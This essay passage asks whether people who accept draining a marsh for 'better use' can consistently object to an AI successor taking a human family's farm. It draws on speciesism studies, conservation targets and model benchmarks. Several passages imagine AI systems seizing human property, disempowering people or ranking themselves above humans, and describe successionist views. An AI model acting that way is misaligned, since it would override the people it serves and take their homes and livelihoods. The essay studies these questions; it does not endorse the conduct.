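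A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts there is enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of people. That may be true of human buyers, but an AI that ran most of the economy could offer much more. A ban on sales would help against such a buyer, but leaving distant regions unallocated would help only if something stopped the AI from settling them first.

### Whether humans would pass the AI's test of competence

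Most human societies would pass the competence test in *Zoopolis* if humans judged them, but an AI might judge them differently. It could point to wars, preventable deaths, and the fact that people built the AI. Carlsmith says that in the usual stories of AI disaster, people build AI without adequate care.

People might also become less competent because of what the AI did to their surroundings, as the frogs did when the farmer lowered the water table. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening at their historical intervals, but on the timescale of digital minds, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. Human institutions that have coped with a revolution every century or so could hardly cope with one every month.

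Horta, Cormier and Rossi think that many wild animals fail the test because so many of their young die. The AI could reason about humans in the same way, but it would be judging a community whose land it wanted. Donaldson and Kymlicka worry about such tests for this reason, since colonists who judged the inhabitants' way of life usually found it inadequate. Even if humans failed a fair test, that would not entitle the AI to their land. Horta would let outsiders intervene for the inhabitants' benefit, so an AI that followed him might end human wars or reorganise human families, but it could not evict anyone to make room for data centres. Many people would still object to being managed and, unlike gazelles, could refuse.

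Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI developers, relies on a less demanding test. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says that people do not trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Filan suggests that humans might look as limited to an AI with institutions far beyond their understanding. Assadi replies that people only need to understand property at the level at which they use it. He gives the example of an ice cream seller on a beach, who does not understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon does not seize his stall.

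Most human adults would pass this test, and the frogs would fail it. Filan objects that animals seem to grasp one simple claim, that they do not want to be killed, and people ignore even that. When he mentions sloths losing their forests, Assadi answers that sloths cannot understand land ownership or negotiate reservations. Assadi adds that animals also kill one another, so they do not take part in a rule against killing. But a baby does not understand land ownership either, and a guardian could speak for a sloth as parents do for a baby.

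### What the claim would cost humans

The family must also say what makes the farm theirs. If they say they need it to live, that reason applies at least as well to the frogs, who could not breed anywhere else. If they say they were there before the AI, the frogs were there before them. Anyone who makes either claim against the AI must grant it to animals too, and then either accept that the farmer wronged the frogs or explain what outweighed the frogs' claim.

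A claim based on labour better distinguishes the farming family from the frogs on its land. The family ploughed the fields and kept the ditches clear, and Locke argued that nobody may seize land that another person has improved. But beavers build dams and maintain ponds, so some animals would also qualify. Many hunter-gatherers would lose their claim, as they did when colonists used Locke's argument against them.

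The family could instead produce their deed, which no frog has. But a deed is only useful against someone who recognises the system that issued it, and the AI might keep its own land registry that lists the farm as vacant.

Assadi argues that AIs would have a selfish reason to recognise human property titles. *The case for AI property rights* says that everyone fears that if seizing property becomes normal, theirs may be next. Assadi told Filan that the property in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars, and that the other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide it among themselves. They don't, partly because each state would then have to worry about its own property. Future AIs will similarly differ in ability, and those that expect newer models to make them obsolete would not want to set a precedent for robbing the useless. Assadi would also give AIs property rights, so that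 they had something to lose.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to be able to own property, make contracts and sue. They use game theory to argue that under present law humans and AIs each do best by disempowering or destroying the other, even though both would suffer from the conflict. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an earlier version of their article, says that giving AIs only the protection from needless harm that some animals have would do little to change this. Their plan assumes that AIs would still want to buy human labour. Assadi, who does not assume this, thinks people could live on income from what they owned.

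If Assadi is right, the family has something to offer that the frogs did not, because respecting the family's deed would help keep every AI's property safe. This reason for respecting the deed would disappear if one AI dominated all the others, or if the AIs could reliably agree to rob only humans. It would also be purely a matter of self-interest and would give the AI no moral reason to leave the farm alone.

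How people have treated animals gives reason to doubt that this fear would restrain AIs much. As Filan points out, people have not spared pigs to set an example for stronger beings that might come later. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about such beings, whereas AIs will know from the start that newer AIs are coming. People who now expect a stronger AI don't have that excuse. Assadi said the argument might be a reason for him to become a vegetarian again, and that he would think about it.

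## Which judgement to give up

Someone who has looked for a relevant difference between the marsh and the farm, and found none convincing, may still be inclined to believe all of these claims:

- The marsh claim: humans may convert wild land to their own use because the human use is better.
- The farm claim: it would be wrong for an AI successor to displace humans because it had a better use for their land.
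- The no-difference claim: the two cases do not differ in any way that matters.

The three claims cannot all be true. If a better use justifies the farmer, and nothing important separates his case from the AI's, then it justifies the AI as well. Any two of the claims are compatible, so consistency requires giving up only one, but more than one may be false. A person could think, for instance, that the farmer wronged the frogs and that people have some further protection that frogs lack.

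### What each choice involves

Giving up the marsh claim means admitting that the value of the wheat did not entitle the farmer to drain the marsh. It does not mean that frogs matter as much as people, and the farmer may have done nothing wrong if he has another justification. But farmland is so widespread that a great many people would have to find another justification or change what they do.

Successionists give up the farm claim. To be consistent, they have to accept this for their own homes and children. They also have to explain why the principle applies to AI but not to a skilled farmer who wants an incompetent neighbour's fields.

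Most people would probably rather give up the no-difference claim. They then need a difference that supports both verdicts, but they don't have to name it at once. A student who reads a proof that 1 equals 2 can be sure it contains a mistake before she finds the division by zero, because she knows that 1 does not equal 2. Someone who is sure that there is a relevant difference between the marsh and the farm is relying on the two verdicts in the same way, and needs both to be secure.

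One can also defend displacing wild animals on the grounds that people need food, rather than that they would put the land to better use. This defence gives up the marsh claim as stated but still permits much of the world's cropland. It offers little reason to refuse an AI that would stop running without the family's river, and anyone who uses it must still explain why the farmer's need should come before the frogs'.

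Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a similar doubt about Sebo's advice that people make some sacrifices for nonhumans while still meeting their own needs. They ask why Sebo assumes that people should meet their own needs if the combined interests of fish and insects could far outweigh ours. They compare his advice to telling a slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less while still meeting his own needs. The comparison works better against luxuries than against food, since a slave owner could live without slaves but few people could live without farmland.

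### One person's proof is another's refutation

A successionist and an animal advocate can both accept that if a farmer has the right to drain a marsh, an AI has the right to take the farm. The successionist accepts the farmer's right and infers the AI's (modus ponens), while the animal advocate holds that taking the farm would be wrong and infers that draining the marsh is wrong too (modus tollens).

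One person reasons that the farmer may drain the marsh, so the AI may take the farm; another reasons that the AI may not take the farm, so the farmer may not drain the marsh. Williamson (2022) explains in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens* that logic cannot favour either argument, because both are valid and share the premise that if the farmer may drain the marsh, the AI may take the farm. A mathematician can often settle such a disagreement by proving the other premise of one argument from accepted axioms, but philosophers seldom have axioms that everyone accepts. Someone with no opinion about the marsh or the farm would learn only that they cannot consistently allow the farmer to drain the marsh and forbid the AI to take the farm.

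Williamson also doubts that intuition can settle such disputes. Someone with good grounds for rejecting a conclusion can suspect that a harmless-looking premise is much stronger than it seems. The marsh claim may be such a premise, because "better use" sounds harmless only as long as frogs are the only ones displaced.

Moral philosophers usually choose between conflicting judgements by a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as adjusting principles and judgements to each other, in the light of relevant arguments and theories, until they agree. Suppose a person approves of the farmer on the principle that newcomers are entitled to land they would put to better use. The principle would also let the skilled farmer take his neighbour's fields, so it needs a limit. The person might restrict it to land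 whose occupants cannot plan their lives. This protects the neighbour and the family, but not an orphaned baby who has inherited a field. Extending the protection to every being that can suffer would cover the baby, but also the frogs. At each step the person has to decide whether to change the principle or the judgement. Rawls treated even firm convictions as provisional, so the person may end up giving up their initial approval of draining.

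Two careful people can reach different equilibria. Scanlon advises finding where they diverged and asking which of them made the better decision there. Here they would probably have diverged over how much weight to give a frog's suffering. Singer complains that reflective equilibrium is nearly empty, because its defenders can treat any criticism of it as one more consideration to weigh. He is right that the method does not determine how much weight anything deserves, but it does rule out simply declaring one of the verdicts beyond revision.

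### How much confidence has to go

Suppose someone gives the marsh claim a probability of 0.8, the farm claim 0.95 and the no-difference claim 0.5. The three claims cannot all be true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2. These add up to 2.25, so this person must lower them by at least 0.25 in total.

At most two of the three claims are true, however the moral facts turn out. A person's probabilities for the three claims add up to the number of true claims they should expect on average, so the sum should be no more than two.

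*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington 1995) explains the underlying rule with a matchbox. The box has length 1 and represents all the possibilities, and each match covers the possibilities in which one claim is true. With this person's numbers, the match for the marsh claim has length 0.8 and the match for the no-difference claim has length 0.5, so they must overlap by at least 0.3. Where they overlap, both claims are true and the farm claim is therefore false, so the farm claim's probability is at most 0.7. The general theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits to Suppes, is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties.

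The person could restore consistency by lowering any one of the three numbers, or by spreading the reduction among them.

| | Marsh claim | Farm claim | No-difference claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| Lowering only the marsh claim | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Lowering only the farm claim | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Lowering only the no-difference claim | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

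A total of exactly 2 leaves no chance that more than one claim is false. If the person thinks there is a 10% chance that exactly two are false, the total must fall to 1.9. This assumes that confidence in a moral claim behaves like a probability. Someone who thinks moral claims are neither true nor false may reject the numbers, but still has to avoid conflicting verdicts.

The no-difference claim is hard to be confident in, because it is true only if every proposed difference fails. Suppose someone considers six proposed differences and is 90% sure that each one fails. If the six are independent, the probability that they all fail is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. A person can therefore reject each proposed difference and still reasonably doubt the no-difference claim.

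### Whether self-interest distorts the verdicts

Rawls wanted reflective equilibrium to start from considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain or lose. The verdicts on the marsh and the farm both fail the last condition, because everyone who makes them depends on farmland for food and belongs to the species the AI would displace.

The two verdicts are still not equally unreliable. A burglar and a householder both have an interest in whether burglary is wrong, but people with nothing at stake agree with the householder. The farm claim has similar support, because most people condemn driving strangers off their land to put it to better use, even when their own ancestors gained from it. This support would be weaker if the AI had a higher moral status than people, since nobody has experience of such a case. The marsh claim is harder to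 check because the frogs cannot give an opinion and nearly all people benefit from converted land.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a visitor from space who knows human science and ethics and has to balance the interests of every being on Earth that might feel. They doubt that the visitor would give humans the priority that humans give themselves. The visitor might well condemn the draining of the marsh, but might also prefer a blissful AI to the family, so the thought experiment casts doubt on both judgements.

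### Experiments with animals and aliens

Psychologists can test what drives these verdicts by changing who the victims are. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) tested Nozick's formula in ten studies with 4,662 participants. The vaccine experiment covered pandas, dogs, squirrels and chimpanzees as well as pigs and humans. Between 25% and 39% of participants, depending on the animal, said it could never be right to kill ten animals to save others of the same species. If the formula described most people's views, hardly anyone would have given that answer.

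In another study, 400 people rated ways of stopping a runaway trolley from killing five zebras, on a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). Switching the trolley towards one zebra averaged 5.03, and pushing one zebra off a bridge to stop it averaged 3.95. With humans in place of the zebras, the ratings were 4.19 and 2.86. Participants rated pushing lower than switching even when the victim was a zebra, although both sacrifice one life to save five. Kahane and Caviola conclude that ordinary people are "deontological all the way down", meaning they accept limits on harming some to benefit others, though the limits protecting animals are weaker.

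*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six further studies with 2,217 Americans. The questions were mostly about which of two individuals to help when only one could get help. Some of the chimpanzees in these stories had mental capacities equal to or greater than a human's, and some choices involved "Atlans", an invented alien species.

| Choice | Human first | No preference | Other being first |
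|---|---|---|---|
| Human or equally capable chimpanzee | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Human or more capable chimpanzee | 53% | 18% | 29% |
| Human or alien from a species as capable as humans | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Human or monkey | 85% | 8% | 6% |

Greater mental capacity made a difference, but only a minority prioritised the more capable chimpanzee. This suggests that few people would give an AI priority over themselves just because it was cleverer.

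In another of these studies, 214 participants judged whom rescuers of different species should save. About 56% thought a human should save a human before an equally capable alien, and 40% thought an alien should save its own kind before a human. When a human had to choose between members of two alien species, 95% said the human should flip a coin. Much of the preference for humans therefore seems to be loyalty to one's own species, which many participants would also accept in aliens.

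However, saving one's own kind first is different from harming others for its sake. In the last study, with 249 participants, 63% would help a human before an alien, but only 35% would harm the alien to help the human. For a monkey, the figures were 82% and 57%. Participants rated the mental capacities of typical aliens and typical monkeys about equally, so perceived capacity does not explain why more participants would harm the monkey. Caviola and colleagues had predicted this result because they suspected a specific bias against beings that people classify as animals. If they are right, the bias is a reason to trust the marsh claim less.

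None of the six studies asked whether an alien may harm a human to benefit its own kind, which would be closest to the AI's case. Caviola and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans to save a larger number of humans. They were less willing to sacrifice robots that were more human-like, mainly because they thought such robots had feelings.

The preference for humans also seems to grow with age. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) gave dilemmas to 622 people, including children aged five to nine. The children often chose to save several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's, although they valued pigs less. This result does not show which group is right, because adults may have learned a prejudice or may understand better what a person loses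 by dying.

### Three authors who stop short

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's review shows how thinkers respond when their own premises seem to require sacrificing humans. It begins with an argument about insects. If a being matters in proportion to its capacity for pleasure and pain, and an insect has at least a millionth of a human's capacity, then the world's roughly 10<sup>19</sup> insects together matter at least as much as ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the number now alive. A second argument is that beings who can deliberate consciously as well as humans deserve at least equal rights, and that AI systems may soon be among them.

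The three authors under review approach such conclusions and then draw back. Birch asks for "proportionate" precautions against causing suffering, but leaves panels of citizens to decide what is proportionate. No ordinary panel would demolish London to save the insects that die there. The reviewers calculate that if each species had seats in proportion to its numbers and its likely degree of feeling, insects might have about a hundred times as many representatives as humans. Sebo has accepted in principle that a large enough population of happy ants would be better than humans, but he doubts that the ants would be happy, especially without humans to look after them. The anthropologist Webb Keane describes how people might come to treat AI systems as gods, and ends by warning against moral reformers.

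The reviewers suspect that Birch and Sebo are partly adapting their conclusions to what the public would accept. They also find it "suspiciously self-serving" to put humans just above a threshold and deny that there could be another above them. The reviewers argue only that if certain common principles are true, humans may matter far less than people think. They don't endorse the radical conclusions themselves, and leave readers to decide whether to accept this or reject the principles.

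Practical reasons for sparing humans are not a stable answer, because they would no longer apply if the facts changed. Someone who is certain that a stranger's life matters more than an ant colony should reject a premise. The best candidate is that many small interests can together outweigh one large interest. But rejecting it creates a problem for the farmer, who defends draining the marsh by adding up the benefits to several hundred bread eaters. If the small interests of ten million ants cannot outweigh a person's life, it is not obvious why slightly cheaper bread for many people can outweigh the lives of voles and herons. The farmer could say that small benefits add up when only animals are harmed, but then he has given up the no-difference claim.

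### Why the marsh claim should give way first

Someone who starts at 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5 should probably take most of the reduction from the marsh claim. The reason given for it, that the new use is better, would not justify taking a neighbour's fields, and even people who approve of harming animals for a benefit often set limits that this reason leaves out. The people making this judgement also gain from the practice at the expense of beings who cannot object. Lowering the marsh claim to 0.5 would bring the total to 1.95 and leave a small chance that more than one claim is false.

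Someone can doubt that a better use justifies draining marshes without condemning every farmer, so giving up this judgement is a smaller concession than it may seem. Growing wheat may still be permissible because people need food, or because frogs cannot plan their lives, although anyone who relies on the second reason would have to give up the no-difference claim.

A committed utilitarian could instead reasonably give up the claim that the family may stay on the farm. Doing so requires being less certain of that claim than of the principle that a larger total of welfare can justify driving people from their homes, and few people are.

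## What reforming human practice would involve

Someone who gives up the marsh claim still has to decide what the farmer should have done, and what his great-grandchildren should do with a farm that used to be a marsh. Both answers depend on the principle that replaces the claim.

| Principle | What the farmer should have done | What his great-grandchildren should do |
|---|---|---|
| Count animals' interests | Drain the marsh only if the gain outweighed the harm | Farm with more care for animals |
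| End new conversion | Leave the marsh alone | Keep the farm but drain nothing more |
| Compensate or relocate | Make a new marsh before draining the old one | Make the new marsh that he didn't |
| Return land | Leave the marsh alone | Flood some or all of the farm |

### Counting animals' interests

Counting animals' interests would be the smallest change. In Queensland, for example, an official deciding whether to let someone clear bush would have to estimate how many animals lived there and what would happen to them. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo argues that people should give some consideration to any being with a realistic chance of mattering morally, though he thinks people may still meet their own needs.

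The official would also need to know how much each animal's welfare counts. Sebo (2021) discusses using the number of neurons as a guide, so that if humans had 40 times as many neurons as mice, they would have 40 times as much welfare at any given time. The real ratio is above a thousand, which would make a mouse count for very little, and Sebo warns that such estimates are only as reliable as the measure behind them. With weights that low, the official would rarely refuse a farm that fed several hundred people. But she might tell the farmer to plough a dry field instead of a marsh if the two would yield about the same, because that could save many animals.

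The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects to any ranking of humans above other animals. Her *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace* summarises the argument of her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018): everything good is good for someone, and everything important is important to someone, so there is no point of view from which anyone could plausibly rank people above frogs. Sebo (2019) explains in a review of the book that, on this view, humans would be more important than other animals only if they were more important to everyone, including the animals.

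Williams started from nearly the same premise and concluded that people may simply favour humans. Korsgaard concludes otherwise because she adds a Kantian step. When the farmer expects other people to respect his need for food, he treats his own good as worth protecting because he is a creature for whom things can go well or badly. If frogs can feel, they are such creatures too, so he cannot consistently treat their needs as worth nothing. He cannot exclude frogs on the ground that he makes his claim as a rational being and they are not rational, because hunger would be bad for him even if he could not reason about it.

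Korsgaard's *The Claims of Animals and the Needs of Strangers* describes animals' rights as "imperfect rights", which they hold against humanity as a whole rather than any one person. On this view, frogs displaced by a farm have less of a complaint against the farmer than against people collectively, for organising farming in a way that leaves frogs nowhere to live. Humanity cannot respond as a group, though international agreements about nature come close.

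Another American philosopher, Martha Nussbaum, argues in *Justice for Animals* (2022) that people treat a sentient animal unjustly when they wrongfully prevent it from living the characteristic life of its kind. A heron needs shallow water to fish in, so a farmer who drains its marsh does it an injustice unless he has a strong enough reason. In an essay in *The New York Review of Books*, Nussbaum asks whether "the wild" still exists. She thinks people now dominate land, sea and air so thoroughly that they are responsible for animals' habitats everywhere, including where nobody lives.

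Nussbaum accepts that human and animal needs can conflict tragically. A farmer who would starve without the marsh may have no acceptable choice. She thinks the right response is to work towards a world where such conflicts no longer arise, for instance by helping farmers grow more on the land they already have.

### Ending conversion and replacing lost habitat

A ban on new conversion would leave existing farms alone, so it would least affect the countries that had already converted most of their land. English farmers would lose little, because most of the fens were drained centuries ago, but farmers in the Congo basin, where most of the forest is still standing, would lose far more.

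A farmer who drains a marsh can compensate the animals only by giving them somewhere else to live, since they have no use for money. If he moves them to a marsh that is already full, most of the deaths will happen there instead. He therefore has to create new habitat on land that has little wildlife, which usually means farmland. If he floods forty hectares of wheat to replace forty hectares of marsh, he gains no farmland. The exchange makes sense only if the drained soil is richer than the soil he gives up, so a rule of full compensation would allow farmers to move their fields but seldom to expand them.

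### Half-Earth and a smaller humanity

The biologist E. O. Wilson proposed in *Half-Earth* (2016) setting aside half the planet's surface for nature. Cafaro (2022), in *Reducing Human Numbers and the Size of our Economies*, cites estimates that closing half of all land and water habitat to intensive use could preserve 85% to 90% of species in the long term. He adds that smaller steps are worthwhile, and that a crowded country could be proud of raising its protected share from 2% to 20% over several generations.

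Cafaro, an American environmental philosopher, objects to the present scale of displacement, which threatens to wipe out millions of species. He doesn't think displacement is wrong in itself, since every species displaces others. His principle might therefore allow the farmer to drain a common kind of marsh in a country that had set aside enough land.

But he thinks setting aside enough land would require far fewer people and much smaller economies. According to one study he relies on, the world could sustain 3.1 billion people with an average income of $9,000 a year. Each country's share of that population would equal its share of the world's cropland. India's population would have to fall from 1.2 billion, its 2010 level, to 341 million. The United States could add 17 million people to its 309 million, though average incomes there would fall to a sixth or less. This is a strange way to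 share the Earth justly with other species, because a country that had ploughed up more wild land would be entitled to more people.

Cafaro would reduce populations by guaranteeing access to contraception and abortion, and by giving tax credits for a first child but not for later ones. He thinks that couples have a right to one child, but that a right to several cannot be universal in a world of eight billion people. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last. He expects societies could return to two-child families in one or two hundred years. Nobody would have to die or leave home under this plan, whereas the family whose river the AI diverts would.

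Ecomodernists, who hope to protect nature through technology, reply that efficient farming can make room for wildlife without a smaller human population. Cafaro thinks the steady flow of bad environmental news proves them wrong. The record on land is more mixed, since farmland has shrunk slightly this century while the world's population has grown by nearly two billion. Still, that decline is far too small to leave half the Earth for wildlife.

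### What governments have agreed and done

In December 2022, the 196 parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which sets 23 targets for 2030. Target 3, in the CBD Secretariat's *2030 Targets (with Guidance Notes)*, calls on countries to conserve and effectively manage at least 30% of land and inland waters and 30% of the sea.

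By August 2026, protected and other conserved areas covered 18.45% of land and inland waters and 10.03% of the sea, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*. Sea coverage was 8.6% in 2024, according to IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026). Forecasts for 2030 differ. Together for the Ocean's *New analysis finds protecting 30% of the planet by 2030* (2026) projects that existing commitments will bring coverage to about 27% of land and 12% of the sea. Dialogue Earth reports a UN review's forecast of roughly 23% for protected land and water.

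Protected-area coverage also overstates how much land is safe for wildlife. Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026) cites a study of more than 160,000 protected areas on land, which found that 73% lost habitat between 2003 and 2019. The total loss was about 1.14 million square kilometres, roughly twice the area of France. Most protected areas have no published evidence of how well they work. Klimmek (2026) counts management assessments for only 6.7% of them.

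Governments reviewed their progress at the UN biodiversity conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. A UN report prepared for the meeting found them falling short on 22 of the 23 targets, according to Dwyer's *COP17* (2026). A scorecard in the CBD Secretariat's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026), based on the indicators that countries report, puts the world 25% of the way to the 30% target and 0% of the way to the target of halting extinctions caused by people. According to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), the conference's own review says that countries will miss the 2030 targets unless they rapidly step up action.

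The main outcome of COP17 was the Yerevan Pathway, a list of priorities for the next four years that includes cutting subsidies that harm nature and giving developing countries more support. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) also lists nearly $2 billion in new funding, far less than the $20 billion a year that developed countries had promised to provide by 2025 and did not. Eco-Business' *COP17* concluded that the summit took few concrete steps against the causes of biodiversity loss, which include harmful subsidies. The framework calls for cutting harmful incentives by at least $500 billion a year by 2030, but the CBD Secretariat's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026) says that far fewer countries have set targets for reducing harmful subsidies than for promoting helpful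 ones.

Even if governments met every target, they would mainly protect species and ecosystems. The target on extinction concerns threatened species, so it would do nothing for common frogs in an ordinary marsh. Another target allows people to hunt and trade wild animals if they do so in a way that is "sustainable, safe and legal". A third calls for eradicating invasive species from places such as islands, which usually means killing many animals. Korsgaard and Nussbaum, who think people owe something to each animal, would want a different kind of agreement.

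### Objections to setting land aside

Much of the land that conservationists most want to protect is in poor countries. Cafaro admits that he doesn't think comfortable people in rich societies can tell poor ones to give up economic growth. But he argues that poor countries must live within ecological limits anyway, because their descendants will suffer otherwise. This gives a poor country a reason to protect its forests, but it doesn't explain why that country should bear the cost. The countries that gained most from clearing their own land could pay. Campaign for Nature estimates that the 30% target needs another $75 billion to $150 billion a year, less than a third of what governments have agreed to cut from harmful incentives.

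Evictions are a more serious objection. Kenya, for example, evicted Ogiek people from the Mau Forest, where they had long lived by hunting and gathering honey, arguing that this was necessary to protect the forest. In 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that the evictions violated the Ogiek's rights, and that Kenya had not shown that the Ogiek were to blame for the forest's decline. A reformer who has rejected the better-use argument for marshes cannot use it to justify removing people from their home to create a reserve.

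Meeting the 30% target need not involve evictions. The target requires governments to respect Indigenous peoples' rights over their traditional territories, which Campaign for Nature says could cover more than a third of the world's land. Governments could come much closer to the target by supporting the people who already look after these places, if those people agree. But according to the UN scorecard, countries report little about whether they recognise these territories, so it is hard to know whether they are keeping this part of the agreement.

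People also need food, and a ban on draining marshes could raise its price. Eating less meat would ease this conflict more than anything else, because livestock take up most farmland. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek estimated in 2018 that a world without animal products would need 76% less farmland, including 19% less cropland. Most of the land saved would be pasture, some of which already supports wildlife. Herders on dry grassland often cannot grow crops instead, but most people in rich countries can eat other foods.

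Price is still an obstacle. According to Nielsen data cited by the blogger jlmasterson, plant-based meat costs twice as much as beef and more than four times as much as chicken, though beans and lentils are cheap.

### What reform would do to the argument

If people stopped converting wild land because they no longer believed that a better use justified it, an AI could not defend taking their farms by appealing to a principle they accepted. They could object without making an exception for themselves. They would not need to finish the reform before the AI arrived, because they could reject the principle sooner than they could restore habitats such as marshes.

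Reform would not restore what people have already taken. The voles that the excavator crushed are dead, and if the great-grandchildren flood the fields, the benefit will go to other voles. The family could say that an old wrong no longer requires them to leave. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1992 that changed circumstances can supersede a historic injustice, for example when many people have come to depend on land that their ancestors stole. His argument is plausible for a family with nowhere else to go, but like the rules in *Zoopolis*, it would also favour an AI that had held the farm for long enough.

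Meeting the governments' 2030 targets would not be enough reform to make the two judgements consistent. Suppose the AI applied the same targets to humans. It would set aside 30% of the land for people, keep enough of them alive to prevent extinction, and allow others to hunt them at a sustainable rate. The family would not think this just, so anyone who considers such a policy good enough for animals still needs to explain why people are owed more.

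### Whether AI would learn from better treatment of animals

Some advocates give a further reason for reform, which is that an AI will treat humans better if humans treat animals better. This is a prediction, and most versions of it assume, as Soffes does, that an AI would copy people's attitude to weaker beings from their writing. For reform to change what it copies, several things have to be true:

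- Changes in how people treat animals have to show up in the text that the AI learns from.
- The AI has to learn a general rule about stronger and weaker beings, and not merely a rule about humans and animals.
- The rule has to survive later training, in which developers deliberately shape how the AI behaves.

Treating animals better would change the written record slowly, because the books people have already written would remain even after a century of kinder farming. jlmasterson suggests a faster approach, adding artificial text written from animals' perspectives to the training data. If this worked, developers could use it without anyone restoring habitat, so the prediction gives people more reason to change training data than to change how they use land.

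Tests of language models support part of the prediction. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) gave models about a thousand statements that discriminate against animals. The models usually recognised the discrimination but seldom judged it morally wrong. When asked to continue statements rationalising harm to animals, the models often did so for pigs, cows and chickens but almost always refused for cats, dogs and dolphins. Many people draw the same line, so the models probably learned it from them. However, most models were slightly less speciesist than the average person on a standard questionnaire about attitudes to animals.

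The models' choices between individuals are more worrying for the family. When a human and an animal had equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for the human. When the animal was more capable, they tended to save it first. Most of the people Caviola and colleagues tested put the human first in both cases. If the models do base these choices on mental capacity, an AI successor that reasoned the same way could conclude that it mattered more than the family. But answers to short dilemmas are weak evidence of what a system would do with power over real people, and none of these dilemmas was about whether a more capable being may take a less capable one's home.

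Another benchmark from 2025, AnimalHarmBench, scored models' answers to several thousand questions on whether they were likely to increase or reduce harm to animals. Scores differed considerably between models, although all had learned from much the same human writing. This suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal. Both benchmarks tested models that are now more than a year old, and current ones may answer differently.

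*Speciesism in AI* also found weak evidence against the assumption that making AI serve human interests automatically makes it better for animals. Making AI care about animals may not automatically make it better for humans either. Developers who can train an AI to care about frogs can presumably train it to care about people, and doing so directly seems safer than hoping it will generalise from frogs. Advocates can reply that an AI would be less likely to lose a concern for every sentient being than a special rule for humans, which it might come to see as arbitrary. But an AI with that concern could also add up everyone's interests and decide that insects or happier machines should have the family's land.
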